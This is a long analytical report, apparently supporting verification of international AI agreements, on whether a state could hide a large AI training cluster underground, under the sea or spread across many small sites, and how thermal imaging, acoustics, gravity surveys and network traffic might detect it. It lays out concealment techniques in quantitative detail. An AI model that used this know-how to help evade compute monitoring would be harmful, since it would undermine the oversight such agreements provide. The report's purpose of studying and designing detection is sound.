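### North Korea's reactors

Analysts have had more practice at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, where the government does not cooperate. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examined Landsat images from January and February 2022. CSIS's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* concludes from warm water at a discharge pipe that the site's older reactor was running. The water had also melted a semicircle in the river ice that was visible without a thermal sensor. Three other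 facilities, including the centrifuge plant, were warm enough to suggest they were "occupied, but not necessarily operational".

The older reactor produces only about 20 to 25 MW of heat, roughly as much as the cluster built from newer chips. Landsat could still detect it because all the heat entered the river at one point, in winter, at a place analysts had watched for decades. The signal would be far weaker if a field of chillers blew the same 20 MW into the air.

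Researchers at Stanford University tested sharper images from HotSat-1. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), which summarizes a seminar on the work, reports that they confirmed a previously dormant North Korean reactor was now likely operational. Analysts and students combined the thermal images with ordinary ones and open sources, so the finding does not show what the thermal images could have established alone. SatVu's *Use case* on Yongbyon describes images from October to December 2023 that show heat at both the older reactor and a new light water reactor, and warm water leaving a pumping station. Before then, observers of the new reactor had to rely on clues such as melting snow.

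In 2025 North Korea renovated the older reactor's building, and since then it has looked colder than its surroundings in thermal images, probably because of insulation. Daily NK's *North Korea installs thermal cladding at Yongbyon reactor* notes that cooling water was still flowing into the river, so the reactor was evidently running. An analyst who looked only at the roof would have concluded that it was shut down. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* says the purpose of the insulation is unclear, since a country short of energy might simply want to keep a building warm.

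Insulating a building forces more of its heat to leave some other way, and an observer has to find where. This is easier at a reactor with a known discharge pipe than at a building whose cooling system nobody has identified.

### Do data centers warm the land around them?

*The data heat island effect*, a recent paper by Andrea Marinoni and colleagues, compares satellite measurements of land temperature at data centers around the world between 2004 and 2024. The writer Andy Masley summarizes its findings in a long critique. After a data center began operating, the land surface was 2 degrees warmer on average and 9 degrees warmer in extreme cases. The effect reached up to 10 kilometers away, and the paper counts more than 340 million people as affected. If waste heat caused this warming, free satellite data would be enough to tell when a data center started up.

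Masley objects that the satellites mostly measured new buildings. On a sunny day, roofs and pavement can be 20 degrees hotter than grass. The researchers used pixels 500 meters wide, so 25,000 square meters of roof and asphalt could raise one pixel's average by 2 degrees, whatever the building contained. The paper did not compare data centers with other new buildings, the obvious way to distinguish heat from computers from heat from sunlit roofs and pavement.

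Masley also checks whether waste heat could warm the land at a distance. The paper reports about 1.5 degrees of warming at 1.6 kilometers. A circle with that radius covers 8 million square meters. If a 100 MW data center delivered all its heat to the ground inside the circle, which is impossible, each square meter would receive 12.5 watts. Keeping the ground 1.5 degrees warmer takes at least 15 watts per square meter, because warmer ground loses heat faster. Masley estimates that only 2 to 5 percent of the heat would reach the ground, enough to warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 degrees, though the exact percentage is a guess.

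Masley's explanation doesn't account for why the temperature jumps when a data center starts operating, since roofs and parking lots appear during construction. He first suggested that builders finish them at the very end, but withdrew this for roofs after readers who knew more about architecture disagreed, and he now calls the jump a mystery. The database may record the end of construction as the start of operation. Waste heat doesn't explain the jump well either, because the temperature levels off after about a month, while operators usually take months or years to fill a data center with servers.

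The mixed-pixel calculation supports Masley on the main point. In a pixel 500 meters wide, the 1,600-square-meter cooling array of a 150 MW site adds about 0.06 degrees, a thirtieth of the average effect in the paper, and most of the data centers in the study are smaller than that site. Warm land may indicate a new large building, but an ordinary photograph shows that more clearly.

The same problem affects detection at Landsat's resolution. A sunlit roof that fills a 100-meter pixel can raise the pixel's apparent temperature by 20 degrees, while the working cooling array raises it by only 1.6. An analyst can reduce the problem by using images taken at night, when the sun no longer heats the roof, and by comparing the site with nearby buildings of similar size and material. Zhang and von Hippel suggest comparing a calm day with a windy one, because wind removes much of a real temperature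 difference but leaves a false one caused by emissivity about the same.

### Checking one site and searching a country

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because computing hardware gives off heat that is "difficult to mask". The paper doesn't test this or give a minimum size for detection. The claim is partly right, because an operator cannot make 150 MW of heat disappear. But a thermal satellite records the temperature of the outermost surface, and a roof blocks infrared just as it blocks visible light. If the cooling equipment is under a roof or behind a wall, the satellite records the roof's temperature and barely detects the warm air leaving through the openings.

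The claim is much stronger when an analyst already suspects a particular building. SatVu's scenes cover 16 square kilometers, enough for a large campus, and the analyst can order several, preferably on cold, clear nights. If rows of cooling units are warm while idle ones beside them are not, the equipment is almost certainly running. A change from one month to the next would show roughly when it started. If a government had declared the site closed, signs that the equipment was running would be strong evidence against the declaration.

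Thermal images would not show what is using the power. CSIS writes that thermal analysis of Yongbyon cannot distinguish a reactor under maintenance from one making plutonium for weapons. A cold result is also weaker evidence than a warm one, because insulation can hide heat, as with the reactor building.

Searching a whole country is far harder, and the available satellites have opposite weaknesses. Landsat covers everything, but China alone fills about 960 million of its thermal pixels. If software wrongly flagged one pixel in ten thousand, analysts would have 96,000 false alarms to check. Smelters, greenhouses and dark roofs would also produce real warm spots. A 150 MW site might be among those warm spots, but it would look like thousands of other places.

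HotSat-2's images are sharp enough to rule out many of these, but covering China once would take 600,000 scenes. At an assumed 100 clear scenes a day, one satellite would need more than 16 years, and ten satellites about 20 months. Analysts would then have to interpret the images. Stanford HAI estimates that one analyst can review about 100 square kilometers a day, so a single pass over China would take 96,000 working days. Software could do much of this work but, as with ordinary images, there would be hardly any examples of hidden sites to train it on.

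Thermal imaging is therefore more useful late in a search. Utility records, shipments of transformers or ordinary images might first narrow the search to a few hundred suspicious buildings in a country. Photographing each one ten times would take only a few thousand scenes. An intelligence agency with better sensors could start from a longer list. Zhang and von Hippel estimated in 2000 that an American spy satellite with a thermal camera behind its main telescope might reach a resolution of 2 meters.

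*Verification methods for international AI agreements* names two ways to evade remote sensing: building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. How well either works depends on how widely the rock, air shafts or water spread the heat.

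## Putting the computers underground or under water

If a state buries a data center, the rock, the air or nearby water has to take all of its heat. Rock is the obvious candidate, but it conducts heat poorly. If the air in a tunnel keeps the wall at a fixed temperature above that of the surrounding rock, each square meter of wall absorbs

heat per area = 2kΔT√(t ÷ πα),

where k is the conductivity of the rock, ΔT the temperature difference and t the time. The diffusivity, α, measures how fast warmth spreads through the rock. Typical values are 2.2 watts per meter per degree for k and a millionth of a square meter per second for α. With a wall 20 degrees warmer than the rock, each square meter absorbs about 280 million joules in a year. The 150 MW example produces 4.7 quadrillion joules in that time, so it would need about 17 square kilometers of tunnel wall.

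A tunnel 10 meters wide and 10 meters high would have to be more than 400 kilometers long to provide that much wall, floor and ceiling. The formula treats the wall as flat, but heat spreads out as it moves away from a tunnel, so the rock would absorb perhaps 40 percent more in the first year than the formula predicts. The tunnel would still have to be about 300 kilometers long. The problem also gets worse with time, because after four years a given wall has absorbed only about twice as much heat as after one, while the computers have produced four times as much.

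Newer chips don't change the answer much. One kilometer of tunnel could absorb the heat from about 0.5 MW of computing for a year, enough for a few hundred H100s, so a 20 MW cluster would still need about 40 kilometers.

The same poor conduction keeps the ground above a deep cavern cool. Heat takes decades to travel 50 meters through rock, so a thermal satellite would record nothing unusual over the computers. An analyst has to look for where the heat comes out.

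### Air shafts and water pipes

Cooling 150 MW of computers with air takes 8,300 cubic meters of air a second underground, the same as on the surface. If the air moves through the shafts at 10 meters a second, the site needs about 17 exhaust shafts, each 8 meters wide, and the same number for fresh air. A large underground mine circulates roughly 500 to 1,000 cubic meters a second, so the site would need as much ventilation as about ten such mines. The operator could instead pump hot water up to cooling towers. This would require far less tunnel but would put the most recognizable equipment back on the surface.

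Water is much better suited to the job. If it warms by 10 degrees, the required flow is

150,000,000 ÷ (4,180,000 × 10) ≈ 3.6 cubic meters per second,

where 4,180,000 is the number of joules that warm a cubic meter of water by one degree. A single pipe 1.5 meters wide can carry this. A site with 1 GW of IT power needs about 24 cubic meters a second, the flow of a small river.

The outfall is then the place to look for heat. Landsat detected the heat at the discharge pipe of North Korea's older reactor, which was at most a sixth of 150 MW, so the full 150 MW would be much easier to find in a similar river in winter. But an operator who pumps ten times as much water warms it by only one degree instead of ten, and the extra pumping takes just a few megawatts if the water doesn't have to rise far. Some commercial sites already do this. *AI's land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean*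 (Kshetri, 2026) reports that the SIN01 data center in Sines, Portugal, returns its cooling water to the Atlantic about 1 degree warmer. Slight warming at an outfall is therefore weak evidence that a site uses little power.

A flooded mine could also store heat. A year's heat from the 150 MW example would warm 57 million cubic meters of water by 20°C. Some flooded coalfields hold that much water, but old workings are often partly collapsed, so the water near the pumps would heat up long before the rest.

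### Reactors inside a mountain

The Soviet Union buried heat sources far larger than any existing data center. In 1950 it began building a plutonium complex inside a granite mountain beside the Yenisei river in Siberia, at what is now Zheleznogorsk. Three reactors started up there in 1958, 1961 and 1964, under roughly 200 meters of rock. Each produced around 2,000 MW of heat at full power, about ten times the heat from the 150 MW example, including its overhead.

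Two of the reactors drew water from the Yenisei, passed it once through the core and returned it to the river. The third had a closed cooling circuit and also heated the city until it shut down in 2010. The Yenisei carries an average of about 3,000 cubic meters a second near the site, so 4,000 MW of heat would raise its temperature by only 0.3 degrees once the water had mixed. The 150 MW example would raise it by about 0.01 degrees.

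So a determined state can bury a large heat load and run it for decades. But American intelligence knew of the complex by the 1960s and called it Dodonovo, after a nearby village. The reactors were inside the mountain, but the closed city that served them grew to around 100,000 people and stood in the open, as did its railway and power lines. These features could draw attention to the mountain without showing how many reactors were inside or how much power they were producing. American monitors entered only by agreement, after the two governments signed a 1997 deal on shutting down plutonium reactors.

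A data center would be easier to hide than the plutonium complex in some ways and harder in others. River water that went through the reactor cores became radioactive, and scientists later traced the contamination for hundreds of kilometers downstream. Cooling water from computers is not made radioactive. A data center also needs far fewer workers, so no city has to grow up around it. But it needs a continuous supply of electricity, whereas the reactors generated their own heat from small quantities of fuel.

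### Data centers in mines and bunkers

Companies have put computers underground for years, mostly for physical security and cheap cooling. The sizes in the table are rounded and based largely on what operators have advertised. The figure for Gui'an assumes the 300,000 servers Tencent has planned for, at 300 watts each.

| Site | Origin | Approximate power | Where the heat goes |
|---|---|---|---|
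| Lefdal, Norway | Olivine mine | Room for about 200 MW | Fjord |
| Green Mountain, near Stavanger, Norway | NATO ammunition store | 20 to 30 MW | Fjord |
| Gui'an, China | Tunnels built for Tencent | Perhaps 90 MW when full | Outside air |
| Boyers, Pennsylvania | Limestone mine | 10 to 15 MW | Water in a flooded part of the mine |
| Pionen, Stockholm | Civil defense bunker | About 1 MW | Outside air and the city's heating network |

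Lefdal comes closest to the 150 MW example. Cold fjord water passes through heat exchangers and cools a separate loop of fresh water, which runs to the computers. The miners left wide halls and a road that trucks can use, so the operator could install equipment without much digging. Norway put its national supercomputer there in 2025. The site shows that a company can cool a large underground data center with ordinary equipment, but nobody has tried to hide it, and it has never run a 150 MW training cluster.

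Attacks on data centers in 2026 led governments to consider building them underground. Iranian strikes in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The Emirates had planned a 5 GW AI campus on a single 26-square-kilometer site in Abu Dhabi. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, officials now expect to spread most of it over several places, build some of it underground, and perhaps put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains in the north. Reuters could not find out how close they were to a final plan. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

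Russia has gone further in its plans. Between 8 and 18 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centers of the internet company Yandex, one of the social media company VK, and one that Sberbank was building. Soon afterwards, the digital ministry recommended underground sites, camouflage and drone defenses for the most important data centers, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*. Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026) reports that the telecom company Rostelecom is discussing a joint underground site with the mining company Nornickel. An underground cluster most needs a power supply and tunneling expertise, and an independent expert told the business magazine Inc. Russia that Nornickel has power stations, gas fields, spare generating capacity and experience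 with tunnels.

The Russian plans are small, however. The same expert expects 5 to 10 buried sites of 5 to 10 MW each by 2031. Even the highest total, 100 MW, is less than the 150 MW example. Another specialist pointed out that suitable sites need stable geology, enough power and good data connections, and few places have all three.

Estimates of the extra cost vary. A consultant at iKS-Consulting told Inc. Russia that burial adds 30 to 40 percent to the usual 1.2 to 1.3 billion rubles per megawatt of IT power, because the builder has to support, waterproof and ventilate the tunnels and plan for fires. For 150 MW, that would add about $0.7 to 1 billion, at 80 rubles to the dollar. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) quotes Larry Hall, who owns an American bunker business. Hall says a hardened bunker costs twice as much as a new building above ground and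 takes over three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years on the surface.

Both estimates are well below the three- to fivefold increase in construction time that Hendrycks and colleagues expect. But they come from people used to much smaller projects, and Hall's clients mostly want less space than an average data center. Tunneling for a gigawatt site might go much more slowly, while a state that starts with a suitable mine could avoid most of the digging. The three-to-five multiple therefore seems too uncertain for a rival to count on.

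### Rock, openings and cables

The builder of a new cavern has to dispose of a lot of rock. At Koopmanschap and Barten's density of 10 MW in 2,000 square meters, the computers of the 150 MW example need 30,000 square meters of floor. If cooling equipment, transformers and access tunnels triple the area, and the ceilings are 8 meters high, the builder would have to remove 720,000 cubic meters of solid rock, which breaks up into about 1.1 million cubic meters of rubble. Trucks that carry 15 cubic meters each would need more than 70,000 loads to remove it, which would take two years at 100 loads a day. Heaped 10 meters high, the rubble would cover 11 hectares.

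Satellites can easily photograph such a heap, and repeated images show how fast it grows. An analyst can estimate the size of the underground space from the heap's volume. But railways, mines and hydroelectric plants produce much larger heaps. At Dinorwig, a hydroelectric storage plant inside a Welsh mountain, builders moved about 12 million tonnes of rock, perhaps six times as much as the data center would require. A cluster that needed only 20 MW would leave fewer than 10,000 truckloads of rock, and one in an existing mine might leave almost no rock.

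The openings are harder to pass off as something else if the site is cooled by air rather than water. A road tunnel has portals and a few ventilation shafts, so 17 exhaust shafts above one would be strange. With water cooling, the analyst looks for an intake, an outfall and a pump house, but these are common along rivers and coasts. People and equipment also need entrances, and there would probably be more than one, either to comply with fire rules or because relying on a single exit is unsafe.

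Power has to enter the mountain as well. A transmission line that ends at a tunnel mouth is conspicuous, but the last stretch can run underground. Dinorwig has about 1,700 MW of generators and their transformers deep in the rock, and buried cables connect it to the grid about 10 kilometers away. An existing underground hydroelectric plant is therefore one of the hardest cases for an analyst. Its tunnels, transformers and water already have an explanation, and the flow through its turbines could carry away the heat of a 150 MW cluster while warming by only a fraction of a degree. As at an ordinary dam, the remaining clue would be a shortfall in the electricity delivered to the grid.

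During construction, seismometers within some tens of kilometers can record the blasts used to break up rock. A series of blasts that moves forward over several months could reveal the direction of a tunnel. However, mines and quarries also blast regularly, and a boring machine produces only a weaker, continuous vibration. Once the computers are running, pumps, fans and transformers send steady vibrations into the rock, but a sensor would probably have to be within a few kilometers of them, inside the country being monitored.

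Inspectors who are allowed to walk over the mountain can also look for the cavern by measuring gravity. If the center of the cavern in the 150 MW example were 100 meters down, it would reduce gravity directly above it by about one part in a million. Portable instruments can measure changes a hundred times smaller. No satellite can resolve such a small feature, so this method requires access to the site.

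Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies beneath 80 to 90 meters of rock, is the best recent example of combining all this evidence. The American, British and French governments revealed it in September 2009, before it had enriched any uranium and only days after Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency about it. In June 2025 General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said an American analyst had studied the site since 2009, including the excavation, the discarded rock, the vents and the electrical systems. Fordow was found even though it needs at most a few megawatts. But Western intelligence services had watched Iran's nuclear program closely for years, and construction sites for data centers are much more common than secret enrichment plants.

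### How well rock protects the computers

Fordow also shows that ventilation shafts are the weakest part of a buried site. In June 2025, the United States dropped twelve of its heaviest bunker-penetrating bombs on two shafts there. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete, and according to Caine, the first bomb at each shaft removed the cover so that the next could fall through.

An air-cooled data center would give an attacker many more openings of this kind. A water-cooled one would have fewer, but its intake, outfall and at least part of its power supply would still be exposed. The Record reports that some Russian data centers have begun strengthening the defenses around their outdoor engineering equipment, which suggests that their operators see the same weakness. Inc. Russia quotes an estimate that protective structures add only 5 to 10 percent to the cost of a surface building. For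 protection against drones alone, they might be better value than putting the data center in a mine.

Cutting off the cooling stops the computing quickly. If all 150 MW went into the air of computer halls with a volume of 240,000 cubic meters, the air would warm by about 30 degrees in a minute. Cold water in the pipes would add some minutes before the chips had to shut down. The chips would survive, and the operator could resume training after repairs.

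Rock therefore protects chips better than it keeps them running. Interrupting a rival's project may be enough for a state that wants to delay it, provided the state can strike again when the repairs are finished, but a deep site is a serious obstacle to destroying the rival's stock of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that heat makes burial difficult is right about engineering and cost, but Zheleznogorsk shows that heat does not make burial impossible.

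### How well rock hides them

A mountain hides most of the evidence Epoch AI's method relies on, but an analyst might still estimate an upper limit on the electrical load from the power line or the water flow.

Burial also shortens the list of places to search. A 150 MW site needs a large cavern, a strong power connection or its own power plant, and usually plenty of water. Few mines and tunnels have all of these, while ordinary buildings number in the millions. If a state digs a new cavern during an agreement, its rivals have several years to notice, but if it filled an old mine with computers before the agreement began, the supply lines may be the only sign they can look for.

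Protection and concealment can also call for different sites. The governor of Kemerovo, a Russian coal region, has proposed putting buildings of 10 to 16 stories into worked-out pits about 300 meters deep. Inc. Russia reports that he also wants to use water from the mines for cooling. The walls of a pit might shield a building from low-flying drones, but any satellite overhead could photograph it. A location may also not stay secret. In April 2026, when the exact site of the first 1 GW cluster in the Emirates was not public, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that supposedly showed it. Two people familiar with the project later told Reuters that the cluster is being built near an air base that Iran had attacked during the war.

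### A hundred thousand H100s on the seabed

Underwater data centers solve the heat problem most directly, because the surrounding sea absorbs their heat. Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed without being detected. They estimated that this would take 150 to 200 MW, with the higher figure for denser hardware. A submarine cable could easily supply that, since these cables already carry gigawatts.

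There are two designs for an underwater data center. In one, a steel capsule holds dry nitrogen at normal pressure, and pumps bring seawater to heat exchangers behind the servers. In the other, a liquid that does not conduct electricity fills the container and carries heat from the chips to the walls. The liquid also resists the pressure of the sea, so the walls can be thinner. At 2 MW per capsule, which is more than anyone has verified in practice, the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules. With 15 to 30 meters between their centers, they would occupy 1.7 to 9 hectares.

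Both designs need no cooling towers or chillers and use less electricity. China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) quotes Li Zhen, a professor at Tsinghua University, who says that cooling takes about a third of the electricity in a conventional Chinese data center and would take a tenth under water. Using less electricity would also make the power supply slightly harder to notice.

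### Warm water at the surface

Current carries the heat away, and Teague and colleagues calculated how fast it must flow to keep the warming hidden. Their threshold is 0.3 degrees, the low end of the natural variation in sea surface temperature. They assume 200 MW, a stream 100 meters wide and a mixed layer 10 meters deep:

current = 200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 meters per second,

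where 4,000,000 is the heat capacity of a cubic meter of seawater. For 150 MW the answer is about 0.13. Most coastal currents are faster than this, so Teague and colleagues consider thermal detection unlikely in open water. The width and depth in the calculation are deliberately unfavorable to the evader, since a real cluster would probably cover more ground and its heat might mix through more water.

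Waste heat warms calm water much more than fast-moving water. A 150 MW cluster 300 meters wide, in water that drifts at 0.005 meters a second and mixes over its full depth of 35 meters, raises the temperature by about 0.7 degrees. In summer, a warm upper layer can limit the mixing to 10 meters, which increases the rise to about 2.4 degrees. A state could hide construction most easily in sheltered inlets and lakes, but the waste heat would also be easiest to detect there.

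The threshold may overstate how much an evader could hide. Tidal currents slow almost to nothing several times a day, and an image taken then would show more warming than the average current implies. An analyst who already suspected a location could also average many images. If the natural variations in 25 images were independent, averaging would reduce them by a factor of five, and a steady warm patch of 0.1 degrees might stand out. Averaging helps little in searching a whole coastline, and satellites that measure sea temperature accurately have pixels at least hundreds of meters wide.

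For comparison, researchers followed the warm plume from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers in satellite images. Younggwang generates about 5,900 MW of electricity, so it probably releases almost 12,000 MW of heat. That is about 80 times as much as the 150 MW example, and it enters the water at the surface instead of 35 meters down. Measurements near existing underwater data centers don't settle the matter either. Kshetri reports that HiCloud, the company behind the Chinese sites, measured less than 1 degree of warming in the water near its modules off Hainan, but that site is far smaller than the cluster in the study, and the figure comes from the operator.

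### Listening for the transformers

An underwater cluster also makes noise. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, which is 100 hertz in China and 120 in the United States. Teague and colleagues estimate that the whole cluster would produce 127 to 147 decibels, on the scale used under water, at a distance of one meter. They expect a sensor to detect the hum down to about 75 decibels. In shallow water the sound weakens by roughly 15 × log₁₀(distance in meters) decibels, which gives a detection range of 3 to 60 kilometers. Their final estimate is 5 to 20 kilometers, because the seabed absorbs more of the sound over long distances.

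That range usually ends inside the territorial sea, which extends 22 kilometers from the coast. The American network for tracking submarines listens in deep water and would be of little use at a depth of 35 meters. A foreign navy would have to place sensors secretly, and a standard air-dropped listening buoy transmits for only about 8 hours.

The tone wouldn't identify a data center either, because ships, pumping stations and offshore platforms all hum at the same frequencies. Teague and colleagues cite a figure of about 156 decibels for a single offshore wind turbine, which is more than they estimate for the entire cluster. If the cluster were in a wind farm, a listener might not hear the computers at all.

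A small underwater drone with sonar could settle the question by imaging the seabed. A few passes would cover 9 hectares. But the drone's sonar and its support ship could alert the host, so Teague and colleagues think an agreement would have to allow such surveys explicitly. A government's refusal would be grounds for suspicion, though navies have many other reasons to keep foreign sonar away from their coasts.

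### Repairs and construction

Maintenance is the strongest argument against training a frontier model under water. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, there were 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Software can restart the training, but someone often has to clean an optical connector or plug it back in. In current designs, the operator has to lift the whole capsule out of the water to replace one part.

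Microsoft's Project Natick suggests that hardware may fail less often under water. From 2018 to 2020 the company kept a 240 kW capsule with 864 servers on the seabed near Orkney, and the servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land. The comparison rests on only 14 failures, which BGR's *China's New Underwater Data Center Has An Unexpected Power Source* gives as 6 among 855 servers under water and 8 among 135 on land. The capsule also held no AI chips, and Teague and colleagues note that a less corrosive atmosphere doesn't prevent optical failures the way it prevents chip failures. Even if every kind of failure became eight times rarer, the large cluster would still be interrupted about every four hours.

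An operator can install spare chips and connections and leave broken ones in place. This costs money and slows training, but a state that cared mainly about secrecy might accept both. The capsules should stand close together for networking, since short copper links reach about 3 meters and common optical links about 50, but their heat is easier to hide if they are far apart.

Every visit for repairs also brings a ship to the same patch of sea, where satellites can photograph it. Radar satellites work at night and through clouds, and analysts can compare the radar images with the position signals that commercial ships transmit. A ship that switched off its signal above the site would stand out.

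The same methods work even better during construction. Around 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and Teague and colleagues think only 20 to 30 of them could install a power cable of the required size. They also expect few shipyards to be able to build the capsules, since only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. This second bottleneck looks weaker than they suggest, because the water pressure on a capsule at 35 meters is only about 3.5 atmospheres, while a submarine has to survive at hundreds of meters. Many makers of industrial tanks could probably build the capsules, so the cable ships are a better target for monitoring.

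Building an underwater data center is still easier to detect than running one, because dozens of capsules, a heavy cable and crane barges have to cross open water. It is no easier to detect if a state finishes the work before anyone is watching, or presents it as a wind farm or a commercial data center.

The seabed does not offer good protection either. The 2022 explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines showed that saboteurs can damage undersea infrastructure, and that investigators may struggle to prove who did it. A single cut in the power cable would stop the whole cluster. In experiments, sound from underwater loudspeakers has disrupted hard drives by making them vibrate, though a training cluster that stores its data on solid-state drives would be less affected.

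### The few megawatts off China

The largest underwater site today is much smaller than the 150 MW cluster that Teague and colleagues imagine. HiCloud's data center, about 10 kilometers off the coast of Shanghai, began full operation in May 2026 with power from an offshore wind farm. According to Teague and colleagues, it was running at 2.3 MW that month, and part of it stands above the water. It would take about 65 such sites to reach 150 MW. China Daily gives the planned capacity as 24 MW. The Indian Express' *How China built world’s first wind-powered underwater data centre off Shanghai* says that the project has already grown from 2.3 to 24 MW, but the higher figure is probably the planned capacity, not what is operating now.

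HiCloud's older site off Hainan has two commercial modules with about 400 servers each, and a target of 100 modules. The American company Subsea Cloud advertises containers of 0.5 to 1.8 MW, but Teague and colleagues found no independent proof that any are operating. Microsoft ended Project Natick in 2024 without building a successor. No one has yet run a frontier training cluster under water, so estimates of how much maintenance one would need are based on land-based clusters and a small capsule of ordinary servers.

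BGR reports that HiCloud has signed an agreement to work on a much larger underwater data center, of 500 MW, and Kshetri writes that the South Korean city of Ulsan is planning one for more than 100,000 servers. If such projects succeed, operators will learn how to do repairs at sea, which Teague and colleagues consider the main obstacle to a secret cluster. Cable ships and rows of capsules will also become common near the coast. An inspectorate would then have to check what declared underwater sites contain, as well as search for undeclared ones.

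For now, Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely choose a mine or an ordinary industrial building. Technicians can walk up to a broken server in either, and trucks can deliver chips without attracting attention. Both might be easier to find than an underwater cluster once they were running, but a state could build them with far less unusual activity. An industrial building also needs no cavern or ships, and a state could use many at once.

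## Spreading the computers over many sites

A state that hides its computers in ordinary buildings can divide them among as many buildings as it likes. Together, 100,000 H100s still draw about 150 MW, all of which becomes heat, but each site needs only a fraction of the power supply and cooling plant that would reveal a single large site. The table divides the 150 MW equally among the sites, with the same overhead and chiller sizes as before.

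| Sites | H100s at each | IT power at each | Facility power at each | Electricity supply | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 150 MW | 195 MW | Transmission line and substation | About 60 large air-cooled chillers |
| 10 | 10,000 | 15 MW | 19.5 MW | One transformer of a size common at factories | About 6 large chillers |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 1.95 MW | Local distribution line | One or two smaller chillers |
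| 1,000 | 100 | 150 kW | 195 kW | 235 amperes at 480 volts | A few small air-conditioning units |

The smallest sites could run on the wiring of an ordinary office building. The newer chips need only 20 MW in total, so each of a hundred sites would draw 200 kW.

### How detection weakens with size

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten tried to establish the size at which each detection method stops working. They conclude that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which they count as 10 MW, is still mostly detectable, primarily by satellite, if nobody disguises it. Below that size, the chances of detection drop sharply. The cooling and power use of a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could be mistaken for a large hospital's, and a site with 100 could be mistaken for any of millions of businesses. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and attract less publicity, so analysts have fewer traces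 to follow.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state actively conceals its sites, observers cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a facility at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Dividing the example among ten sites would put each at the bottom of the range.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold of 10,000 rests on one open study, the test of Clymer's classifier. It is a rough guide to where detection becomes difficult, and negotiators should not treat it as a guarantee.

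Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining methods that fail in different ways, such as satellite images and electricity records. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites and can also photograph a site from the side, but a state can close its airspace to them. One of the eight proposals they review would monitor every cluster above 16 H100s. At the rate in the table, 16 H100s would draw about 24 kW, and none of the physical methods they consider could find a cluster that small from outside.

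### Keeping distant sites in step

The main difficulty of dispersal for the evader is communication between sites. In ordinary training, chips combine their results after each round, including a correction for every parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). For a model with a trillion parameters and 16 bits per correction, each exchange involves 16 trillion bits. If a round takes 5 seconds and the exchange can add only a quarter of a second, the link between two sites has to carry 64 terabits per second. That is about a third of the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable.

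DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes these exchanges much rarer. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone on its own share of the data, perhaps for hundreds of rounds. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved:

Δ = (1 ÷ M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m),

where M is the number of sites, θ_old the shared parameters after the last exchange, and θ_m the parameters now at site m. The system treats the average, Δ, as one large correction to the shared model, and every site continues from the result. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the inventors went up to 500 rounds between exchanges, which reduced the required bandwidth 500-fold with only a small loss of performance.

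A later version sends the model in pieces while the chips keep working. With an exchange every 100 rounds, the trillion-parameter model would need a steady 32 gigabits per second, or 8 if the sites shorten each number to 4 bits. Many companies rent connections of that size.

Dispersal creates a new kind of evidence by putting this traffic on outside lines. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the distinctive traffic of a training cluster normally stays on its internal network, where outsiders cannot intercept it. A furniture warehouse that sent 8 gigabits per second day and night would puzzle its network provider, but in a breakout the provider would probably be helping the government. Encryption would hide the contents from a foreign eavesdropper, and an ordinary data center could send that much without attracting attention.

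### Large campuses and small sites

Multi-site training can mean using a few large campuses with dedicated fiber or many small sites on ordinary connections. Discussions often conflate the two, although they have very different implications for concealment.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025, describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run across 23 large campuses in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber joins the campuses, which exchange corrections after every round. Because the model has 72 trillion parameters, neighboring campuses need a link of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen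 a 100-day run by at most five days.

The signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometers, a small delay when each round lasts about 5 seconds. Delays may slow other designs more. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), by staff of the optical fiber maker Corning, found in a simulation that distances of tens to hundreds of kilometers can significantly reduce the share of time that chips spend computing.

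Companies have already trained this way on a smaller scale. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data center buildings, and that Nvidia tested a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected most training to stay at single sites for the next two years. The largest campuses were growing fast enough, and connecting several of them would add points of failure, so the rarity of multi-site training is only weak evidence that it is hard.

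Linking large campuses solves a power supply problem but doesn't hide them. The smallest campus in Epoch AI's example would use twice as much power as the 150 MW cluster, and connecting the campuses would require digging thousands of kilometers of trench. An evader would need to use small sites, and demonstrations with small sites have been much more modest.

### What small sites have achieved

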